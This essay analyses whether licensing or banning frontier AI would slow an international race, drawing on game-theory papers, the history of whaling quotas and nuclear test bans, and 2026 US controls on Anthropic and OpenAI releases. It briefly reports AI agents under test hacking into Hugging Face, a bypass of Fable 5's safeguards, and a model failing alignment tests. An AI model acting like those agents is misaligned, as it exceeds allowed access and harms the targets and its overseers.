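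*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each prefer to stop second, where the choice to stop is permanent. If news of a stop travels slowly, the firms may race until disaster strikes. Somewhat faster news encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. Very fast news restores that equilibrium, because a firm can respond to its rival's stop almost at once. Firms also keep racing if they think their rival is likely enough to be a fanatic that will never stop.

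A treaty could reduce the first danger by requiring both sides to stop on the same day, so that neither waits for the other. Its inspectors could then report quickly, and only on whether each country was complying, as they might with companies. This rule would work well for data centre locations but badly for updates on internal capabilities, which governments may still need in order to know when AI is becoming dangerous enough to stop.

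### When rules help companies

Companies do most of the racing, and they wouldn't suffer all the harm from a catastrophe. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but face a probability p of a disaster that wipes out their winnings. When developers expect to reach a very large prize soon, safe development is best for the group if p is above 1 − 1/s, but developers adopt it without regulation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

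If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, developers in the model cut corners when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Regulation helps in this range because they would all do better if everyone was careful. Above 78%, they are careful anyway. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm.

The 15% risk in Roussel and colleagues' model would fall in the range where speed wins. But a developer in Han and colleagues' model can lose only what it gained from the race. The boundaries stay the same when Han and colleagues consider disasters that spread to the other racers, but their model still has no equivalent of human extinction. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary product failures, where a licence could easily be too strict, but a poor guide to superintelligence.

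A licence can also regulate the wrong thing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top scientists in every field, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%.

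Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, does much less. The labs take the extra computing power from their customers, raise capability research from 50% to 75% of the total, and still face a 54% risk. They speed up because safety research makes each month of racing less dangerous. Gan therefore doubts that the accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 will slow the race. It requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

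These models assume that developers calculate risks well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested people instead. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate reward but increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Participants chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

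They responded more to each other. A player was more likely to make an unsafe move if the opponent had just made one, and this held in every version of the analysis. Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind has the same effect is weaker, because its statistical significance depends on what else the analysis includes. Both findings come from exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han did after their planned tests found nothing. Strangers in a short game are also very different from governments with intelligence agencies and months to decide. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a higher C alone would make rivals stop, and to think that if one visibly held back, the other might too.

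### Whether states will race regardless

People who expect a race whatever the models predict usually point to fear of defeat. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Roussel and colleagues' model can't represent such officials, because it caps W at 1, so a safe loss is never worth less than zero.

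In the simplified example, if losing to a rival is exactly as bad as a catastrophe, W equals 1 + C, and no value of C is high enough to sustain an unmonitored pause, because making the catastrophe worse makes defeat worse by the same amount. But even officials who see defeat this way would keep a pause if they thought the rival had at least an 82% chance of catching a cheat in time to respond. For a licence with a 5% risk, they would need to put the chance at 88% or more. So whether states are bound to race depends on inspection as well as on their values.

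Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race partly for safety, because a healthy lead would let it slow down at the most dangerous moment and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. The political scientist Graham Allison expects AI to be at the forefront of the "fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", a contest between an established power and a rising one. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Other critics of a ban pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had recently announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

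Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the United States might lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. They think Aschenbrenner's plan needs China to wait quietly while the United States builds a decisive advantage, and then to accept American terms. They think it also needs an American government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Dung also worked on the Roussel model, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

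They doubt that China is racing at all. In public, it isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is racing came almost entirely from people associated with the United States, many of them in the technology industry. The American government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China.

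This usefully corrects the idea that China has already made its choice, but it doesn't show that China would accept a pause. A government with a secret programme would also say little about it, and Alibaba's plan shows that at least one large Chinese company wants superintelligence. China has also dismissed American talk of pacing as a Cold War tactic. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that China might start racing if it came to believe the United States already was. In a trust dilemma, that belief can be enough to start a race neither country wanted.

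They aren't confident that a ban would last. States might refuse the monitoring a ban would need, and better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research, and want the United States to share its results even if China shares nothing in return. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accident on either side would have harmed both.

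Sharing safety methods would make a race less dangerous, but it could also make a pause harder to keep. In the simplified example with W at 1, if sharing cut the risk of racing from 15% to 5%, a pause would hold only if C exceeded 9 instead of 2.33. Sharing would clearly be worthwhile if the two countries were going to race anyway. If they were close to agreeing on a pause, they would need better inspections or a smaller winner's advantage to offset the stronger incentive to race.

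## What happened when permits gave way to bans

Few activities have gone from permits to a ban, so direct comparisons of the two are rare. Whaling and nuclear testing are two of the best-documented cases. In both, governments first allowed the activity within limits and later tried to stop it, and many of the same countries took part throughout.

### From licensed shore stations to the open sea

Modern Antarctic whaling began in 1904 on South Georgia, an island under British control. Britain charged for licences to run shore stations there and limited the number of stations and how many catcher boats each could use. In 1916 it cancelled the licences of Norwegian companies, as Holt describes in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*. Norwegian whalers later invested in factory ships that could process whales at sea. From 1925 a ramp at the stern let crews haul whole whales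 on deck in the open ocean, where nobody needed a British licence. By 1930–31 there were 41 factory ships in the Antarctic. Whales were plentiful offshore, so the industry would probably have gone there eventually, but Holt thinks the burdensome licences encouraged the move.

That season the companies produced more oil than they could sell, so they agreed on a quota for each expedition. To add up catches of different species, they created the blue whale unit, based on how much oil each species yields. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales.

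### One quota for every fleet

After the Second World War, governments used the same unit to limit the total Antarctic catch. They set the first limit at 16,000 units for the 1946–47 season, about two-thirds of the average catch before the war, according to *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993). The 1946 treaty that created the International Whaling Commission barred it from restricting the number of factory ships or dividing the quota among them. Each expedition therefore tried to catch as much as possible before the fleets together reached the limit, a race people called the "Whaling Olympics".

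The table uses figures from the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LII* (1964) for factory ships and their catchers.

| Season | Rule | Factory ships | Catchers | Average horsepower of a catcher | Days in season | Barrels of whale oil per catcher per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–47 | One shared quota | 15 | 129 | 1,233 | 121 | 120 |
| 1955–56 | One shared quota | 19 | 257 | 1,945 | 58 | 121 |
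| 1961–62 | Each country sets its own limit | 21 | 261 | 2,723 | 117 | 60 |
| 1962–63 | National shares of one quota | 17 | 201 | 2,957 | 117 | 57 |

Between 1946–47 and 1955–56 the number of catchers doubled and their engines became over 50% more powerful, but the fleet produced only 4% more oil. The season shrank by 63 days, about half because it opened later and the rest because the fleet filled the quota sooner. Catch shares later slowed the same wasteful race in American fisheries.

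From 1955–56 all the fleets except the Soviet one agreed among themselves to limit the number of catchers per factory ship. By 1958–59 there were 9% fewer catchers, but the average engine was 23% more powerful, so total horsepower had grown by about 12%. A limit on the number of AI data centres could fail in the same way if developers built larger ones.

The shared quota explains only part of the race. It gave whalers a particular reason to hurry, but they already had reasons to build bigger fleets. They had expanded their fleets just as eagerly before 1931, when there was no quota. When the commission suspended its limit for two seasons from 1960–61 and left each country to set its own, the number of catchers still rose from 220 to 261.

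The quota also did little to protect the whales. Gambell writes that the whaling countries kept it far too high because their companies insisted, even though stocks were obviously declining. The unit also let crews fill the quota with whichever species they could find. The Antarctic catch of blue whales fell from 9,192 in 1946–47 to 947 in 1962–63, while whalers turned to fin and then sei whales. The commission agreed to abolish the unit in the early 1970s, but Fitter complained in *USA Gets Tough on Whales* that the next quota was still unrealistically high.

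### Shares that few countries could fill

Since the commission couldn't divide the quota, the five countries with Antarctic factory ships negotiated shares outside it. Norway and the Netherlands left the commission in 1959 when the talks failed, and returned after a deal in 1962.

| Country | Share in 1962–63 (blue whale units) | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6,150 | 6,150 |
| Norway | 4,200 | 1,381 |
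| Soviet Union | 3,000 | 2,816 |
| Netherlands | 900 | 458 |
| Britain | 750 | 503 |

The number of catchers fell by almost a quarter that season, but a shortage of whales is a more likely cause than national shares. Only Japan filled its share. The other four countries could have caught more under the agreement, so their shares weren't what limited their catch. A catcher produced less than half as much oil per day as it had in 1955–56, and two Norwegian factory ships went for scrap. Whaling is therefore weaker evidence about shares than the fisheries study, because the whalers adopted them when there were few whales left to race for.

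A country could transfer part of its share only by selling a factory ship, so ships had value as permits, apart from any whales they might catch. Japan's share rose from 33% to 41% after it bought one Norwegian and one British ship. By the time of the *Arrangement Between Japan, Norway And The Union Of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), only those three countries were still sharing the catch, and shares were no longer transferable. The arrangement would have ended at once if another member of the whaling convention had sent a factory ship to the Antarctic. A closed group can agree on shares fairly easily, but one serious newcomer may undo the agreement.

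### The moratorium and its exceptions

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial quotas to zero from the 1986 season (EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*). Officially this was a pause, with a review of whale stocks due by 1990 at the latest and new quotas possible. The commission's scientists missed that date, but in 1991 most of them recommended a cautious formula for setting quotas. The commission adopted it with changes but has kept the quotas at zero.

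The whaling ban has outlasted its conditions mainly because any change needs a three-quarters majority. Whaling countries used this rule to block lower quotas in the 1960s, and opponents of whaling have been able to use it to block higher ones since 1982. The Maritime Executive's *IWC member states block plans to restart commercial whaling* describes a recent failed attempt to end the ban. A conditional ban on superintelligence could also outlast its conditions if lifting it required a large majority. Companies would then have less reason to prepare for its end, but governments that had joined in the hope of building superintelligence later might leave.

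The ban also had two large exceptions. A government that objected in time didn't have to obey it, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected. Any member could also issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Each member decided how many whales its research needed, and the convention required the carcasses to be processed, so the meat usually went on sale. Iceland filed no objection, but it whaled under research permits until 1989. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a belated objection, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018).

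The International Whaling Commission's table *Total catches* shows how much whaling continued. It leaves out subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples, which the ban allows, and a few small illegal or unofficial catches.

| Year | Under objections, or outside the commission | Under research permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 6,361 |
| 1988 | 0 | 348 | 348 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | 1,921 |
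| 2022 | 999 | 0 | 999 |

Whale catches fell by 95% in two years. The Soviet Union stopped its Antarctic hunt, and Japan had agreed to withdraw its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. But Japan began issuing research permits as soon as its commercial Antarctic hunt ended. Its research catch in the Antarctic and the North Pacific grew from 273 whales in 1987 to 1,243 in 2005.

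Almost all the whaling that continued under the ban was therefore legal. The illegal catches on the commission's list, nearly all of them South Korean, never exceeded a few dozen whales a year. An AI ban that let each government approve its own large training runs for "safety research" would have much the same loophole as the whaling ban, and use of the loophole would probably grow in the same way.

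### Why the ban was affordable

Most of the decline in whaling came before the ban. Whalers killed more than 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, about eleven times as many as in 1986. Whaling was already declining by the 1970s, which Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) attributes to depleted stocks, new regulations and changing consumer demand. Cheaper vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in margarine and soap. Some countries had stopped whaling before the commission asked them to.

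Whaling shrank even where it stayed legal, which supports this explanation. Norway took about 2,000 minke whales a year before the ban, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Because Norway objected to the ban, it can set its own quotas, but its catch has never since reached half that level. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Its catch fell from 640 whales in 2018 to 270 in 2022, partly because it stopped whaling in the Antarctic. If demand had been strong, both countries would probably have caught far more.

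The ban still ended the remaining Antarctic hunt for profit, and without it, some whale populations might have attracted hunters again as they recovered. But for most countries, the ban meant giving up an industry that was already small or gone, which is much easier than giving up one that investors expect to transform the economy.

### Moving nuclear tests underground

The governments that first restricted nuclear testing still considered it important. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, largely because of radioactive fallout, but still allowed underground tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. They observed this limit from 1976, although the treaty didn't come into force until 1990. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has never come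 into force.

The averages below cover all countries and come from Fedchenko's yearly counts in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*. They omit 1963, when the first treaty took effect late in the year.

| Years | Rule | Tests per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–58 | None | 57 |
| 1959–60 | Informal pause by the three nuclear powers | 1.5 |
| 1961–62 | None, after the pause collapsed | 125 |
| 1964–74 | Treaty members may test only underground | 62 |
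| 1975–90 | Superpowers also agree to the 150-kiloton cap | 46 |
| 1991–96 | National pauses and talks on a full ban | 6 |
| 1997–2017 | Full ban, not in force | 0.5 |

The 1963 treaty barely reduced the number of tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain together conducted 57 a year in 1955–58 and 55 a year in 1964–74. They moved the tests underground and kept improving their weapons. This was almost pure displacement, but it was still worthwhile because a fully contained underground test releases very little fallout. No member went back to testing in the atmosphere. France and China, which hadn't joined, conducted another 69 atmospheric tests between them.

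There is little sign that permission to test underground intensified the competition. Unlike the whaling quota, it was unlimited, so no country had to hurry to claim a share before others used it up. The treaty may have prolonged the competition instead. Once most of the fallout was gone, the public had less reason to demand an end to testing, and governments took another 33 years to agree on a full ban. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could reasonably worry that licensing would prolong the AI race in the same way, by removing the most visible dangers first.

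There were fewer tests per year after the 1974 agreement, but the number had already fallen to about 53 a year in 1971–74. The number of tests just below the cap is also hard to determine, because the American government published many yields only as a range of 20 to 150 kilotons. American seismologists concluded that the largest Soviet tests were consistent with a limit of about 150 kilotons, so some were probably close to it.

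### How the tests stopped

Two earlier pauses had failed. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States soon followed, and in 1962 countries conducted 178 tests, more than in any other year. In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped again, alone. The United States conducted 14 tests in 1986, and in 1987 the Soviet Union resumed and conducted 23.

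The pauses that began in Moscow in 1991 and Washington in 1992 lasted. The obvious difference was the end of the Cold War. Neither country had to fear that the other would use the pause to get ahead, and both had data from hundreds of tests and increasingly good computer simulations. Formal talks on a full ban began only in 1994, so the treaty confirmed what the two countries that had tested most were already doing.

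France and China hurried to finish their nuclear tests before the ban, with ten in 1995 and 1996, compared with three in the previous two years. China conducted its last test eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature. A similar rush to complete large AI training runs before a ban could be much more dangerous, because each run might produce a more capable system that its owner could keep using.

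The ten tests since then were by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, last reviewed in October 2025, records no test after 2017. It credits the treaty with helping to create a strong norm against testing, even though the treaty can't take effect until nine more countries ratify it, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The record supports this view, but the largest nuclear powers also benefit from the norm. The United States has conducted over 1,000 tests and China 45, so a ban on further tests helps preserve the American lead in test data.

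### What AI would make harder

Nuclear explosions are hard to hide. Seismic stations around the world recorded North Korea's test in September 2017, which visibly moved the side of a mountain. When a researcher suggested that North Korea had secretly tested twice in 2010, seismologists at Columbia University used earthquake records to rule out any explosion larger than one ton, unless the testers had muffled it. Inspectors can find the large amounts of electricity and chips that a large AI training run uses, but from outside the run looks much like the ordinary work of a data centre. As algorithms improve, developers may be able to train equally capable models with smaller runs.

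Whaling is a better warning about how hard violations can be to detect. Factory ships were enormous and stayed at sea for months, yet the Soviet Union killed more than 100,000 whales that it never reported. Most of these kills came before 1972, when the commission began placing international observers on the fleets. Until then, the inspectors on board worked for the government whose ships they inspected. AI inspectors would also need to come from rival countries.

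Nuclear testing also shows that a ban can be easier to verify than a cap. Experts agreed that North Korea had set off an explosion in 2017, but their estimates of its size ranged from 50 to 1,000 kilotons. Fedchenko explains that a good estimate requires detailed knowledge of the local rock. If North Korea had been subject to the 1974 treaty's 150-kiloton cap, other governments could have argued for years about whether it had complied. An AI ban would have this advantage only if inspectors could recognise any prohibited run. A ban on runs above a compute threshold would have the same problem as the 1974 treaty, because inspectors would still have to measure a run's size.

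The largest difference between frontier AI and these earlier cases is probably the value of the activity. Governments banned whaling when they could replace whale oil, and stopped nuclear tests when they could rely on simulations and old data, but frontier AI is becoming more valuable each year. The closest parallel is 1963, when the superpowers still badly wanted to test and accepted a ban on one method because they had another. Existing models and specialised systems for medicine or science might substitute well enough for some of what people want from superintelligence, but they wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted it in order to dominate its rivals.

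Finally, neither ban had to be perfect. Whale populations can survive the loss of 999 animals in a year, and ten nuclear tests in two decades didn't cause a catastrophe. If a ban on superintelligence worked as well as the test ban, only ten secret projects would take place in twenty years. If each had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk would be about 10%. By comparison, 46 such projects a year would carry a 37% risk in the first year alone. Licensing could keep the total risk equally low if it allowed twenty supervised projects over the same twenty years, each with a 0.5% risk, and nobody built anything outside the scheme.

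## What US control of model releases in 2026 shows

Frontier AI has a small licensing record of its own. For several weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government decided who could use the best models of two American companies.

### From Mythos to a secret framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company kept it from the public. It gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic chose this first restriction itself. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the model's abilities worried an administration that had come to office promising to deregulate AI, and some officials publicly talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

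In May, President Trump reportedly dropped an executive order because he feared it would slow American companies in their competition with China. On 2 June he signed another, which asked officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers may ask whether an upcoming model counts as a "covered frontier model", let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. The abandoned order had allowed 90 days. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, former Trump adviser David Sacks said the shorter period let companies take part "without delaying new model releases".

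The order also ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models (quoted in Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, and only trusted partners received Mythos 5. Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including Anthropic employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

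The two sides disagreed about who was to blame. According to Digital Today, an American official said Anthropic had refused to fix vulnerabilities. Sacks said Amodei had rejected requests to fix them or halt the model. Anthropic replied that other companies' models carried similar risks. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US could not withdraw through export controls.

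The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

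OpenAI faced milder restrictions. On 25 June Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance. The next day OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Sam Altman told staff that officials were "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had cleared the model for general release after more tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

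| Model | Restriction | Next step | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No customers from 12 June | Selected American organisations from 26 June | 14 days |
| Fable 5 | No customers from 12 June | General access from 1 July | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved companies at first, from 26 June | General access from 9 July | 13 days |

Officials finished the voluntary framework on time in August but refused to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The threshold that determines which models the framework covers is classified. People briefed on the framework told reporters that it applied only to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It didn't clearly define either term, and it left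 out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't released the framework.

### Whether this was licensing

The control on Anthropic was clearly licensing, because the company needed a licence and the government could refuse it. OpenAI's case is harder to classify. The White House told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI also called its limited preview voluntary, although it objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default".

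Critics think the first case explains the second. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could see what had happened to a competitor two weeks earlier, so a request from the same government carried an implicit threat. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, calls it an informal licensing regime without consistent rules.

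The critics describe the companies' behavior more accurately. OpenAI didn't want a staggered release, yet it held the model back until officials were satisfied. But the threat was less certain than the phrase "de facto licensing" suggests. The White House reportedly had no plan to extend Anthropic's export controls to other companies, and the controls' legal basis was untested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software wasn't an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government withdrew it 18 days after imposing it.

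The short shutdown also suggests that governments find it hard to punish a company whose product they want. Federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back. If an authority withdraws a licence from the developer of the best cyber-defence tool, the people who defend the country's power grid lose that tool too, and the authority will probably look for an exemption within days.

### Whether companies hurried to qualify

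If licensing intensifies the race, companies should have hurried to qualify, and customers and allied governments should have competed for access. American releases should have come faster, and China should have sped up in response. Supporters of licensing would instead expect companies to put more work into tests and safeguards without speeding up. They would also expect the shutdown of Fable 5, the closest thing to a ban, to send customers to models outside the government's control.

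Companies hurried mostly to satisfy officials. Anthropic trained its new filter in under three weeks. Altman said OpenAI made many changes during its talks with the government, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI also sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. This fits the supporters' prediction better, because a company couldn't get its model approved sooner by making it more capable.

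Some of the cooperation had little to do with safety. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry if the government could switch off the company's products. When officials have wide discretion, a company may gain as much from good relations with them as from a good safety filter. This is ordinary rent seeking, like that of the Indian importers who moved to the capital to be near the licensing office.

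Developers were also not competing for a fixed number of places. Under the August framework, a developer with a state-of-the-art model takes on a review, while weaker competitors can sell without one, so the licence premium might be negative. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories worry about the opposite, that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Developers would then want the review as a mark of quality, and would need a state-of-the-art model to get it. This is the clearest way the American framework could start a race to qualify, although the laboratories described a fear of losing customers and did not report having lost any.

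The secrecy of the rules gives the largest companies a further advantage. According to Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. A developer that doesn't know where the threshold lies can't plan a product around it, but one that helped edit the draft can at least guess where it is.

### Access as a privilege

The evidence about access is stronger. When only 20 companies can use a model, they can improve their products and repair their software with it before their competitors can. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to give the rest of its Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, access to Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress warns that the White House could secretly give one political party's national committee early access before an election and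 deny it to the other.

The value of early access depends mainly on how long it lasts. A 13-day lead with GPT-5.6 was probably worth little to most of the approved companies. But if trusted partners regularly got each new model 30 days before everyone else, and a new model arrived every ten weeks, they would have a better model than their competitors about 43% of the time. Other companies would then have good reason to lobby for a place on the list of partners, and existing partners would have good reason to oppose additions.

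There is less evidence about allied governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that allies waited to see the framework and in August were still guessing how the administration would use it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The June controls had also treated a Canadian employee much like a Chinese one, so even close allies had reason to doubt that their access was secure. They might respond by asking Washington for better terms or by funding their own models. Only the second would add a competitor to the race, and the reporting on the framework doesn't show that any ally did this because of it.

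### Whether development sped up

OpenAI released models at about the same pace before and after the restrictions. GPT-5.5 came out in April, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 followed 8 to 12 weeks later. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, dates the next major release to 3 September, about ten weeks after that preview. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Astra only to businesses because it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's own "critical" level of hacking ability.

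In late September OpenAI pulled the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1, Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI's own tests therefore held up this release, as the government's request had held up one in June.

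Capabilities may have risen faster in the autumn. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 when it came out on 9 November, 67 days after GPT-6 Astra's release began. At the earlier rate, the record would have risen by only about 2.6 points in that time.

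This evidence does not show that the release controls caused the difference. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, and companies start work on a model long before they release it. Cotra and Denain also found that OpenAI's pretraining had begun to improve much faster in early 2026, before the government imposed any restrictions. Competition was already intense as well. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes all the leading companies as moving at "breakneck speed" in July, but does not explain what caused the race.

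The same data also offer little support for licensing. If the controls had noticeably slowed progress at the frontier, the record score should have risen more slowly than before, and it didn't.

### Customers and Chinese models

Many American companies use Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record, the chairs found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

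Those reasons applied both before and after 12 June, so the report is weak evidence that the controls drove customers away. A better test would compare weekly use of Chinese models before, during and after the 19 days without Fable 5. That test might still show only a small effect, because customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to other American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A longer ban that covered every American company would leave customers with fewer alternatives.

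The sudden shutdown may still have made customers see closed models as less reliable. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it whatever officials in Washington or Beijing decide. If a licensing scheme can cut off a closed model overnight, that model's users have a reason to keep an open one ready. The August framework does not limit open models, and Nolan notes that it therefore leaves out the ones that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

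### China's response

Chinese companies kept releasing strong models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. According to The Next Web, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%. So a company outside the American framework took some precautions of its own, but it still released a model far better at hacking than its last one, and nobody can recall the published weights.

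Although the Chinese government had dismissed pacing as a Cold War tactic, its economic planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. These steps followed a year of alarming AI incidents and a summit in September, so there is little reason to credit them to US controls that lasted less than three weeks. They also don't look like signs that China had just decided to race because the US had licensed American laboratories.

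Chinese readers got a fairly accurate picture of the American framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), published in the business outlet Yicai, reported that the framework was secret, nominally voluntary and limited to closed models. Gao quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls it a system of "soft compliance" because a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. A Chinese official who read the article would learn that American companies now had to please their government, but would see no sign that they had agreed to slow down.

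### Release and development

The American measures mostly controlled when outsiders could use a finished model and left companies free to train the next one. Most proposals for international licensing would restrict training itself, because a model that might escape control is already dangerous inside the company that built it. In 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. An unreleased model was partly responsible, so a rule about public release would have applied too late to prevent the attack.

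A delay before release also slows a company much less than the same delay before training. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company finishes a new model every ten weeks and each model waits four weeks for review. If the company trains the next model during the review, customers get each model four weeks later, but they still get a new one every ten weeks. If the company can't start the next model until the review ends, a new one arrives only every 14 weeks, which reduces the number of models from about five a year to fewer than four.

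Release control might even make the internal race worse. A company that can't yet sell its best model still has the chips to run it and can use them for research. The public and regulators in other countries then see a model further behind the company's best.

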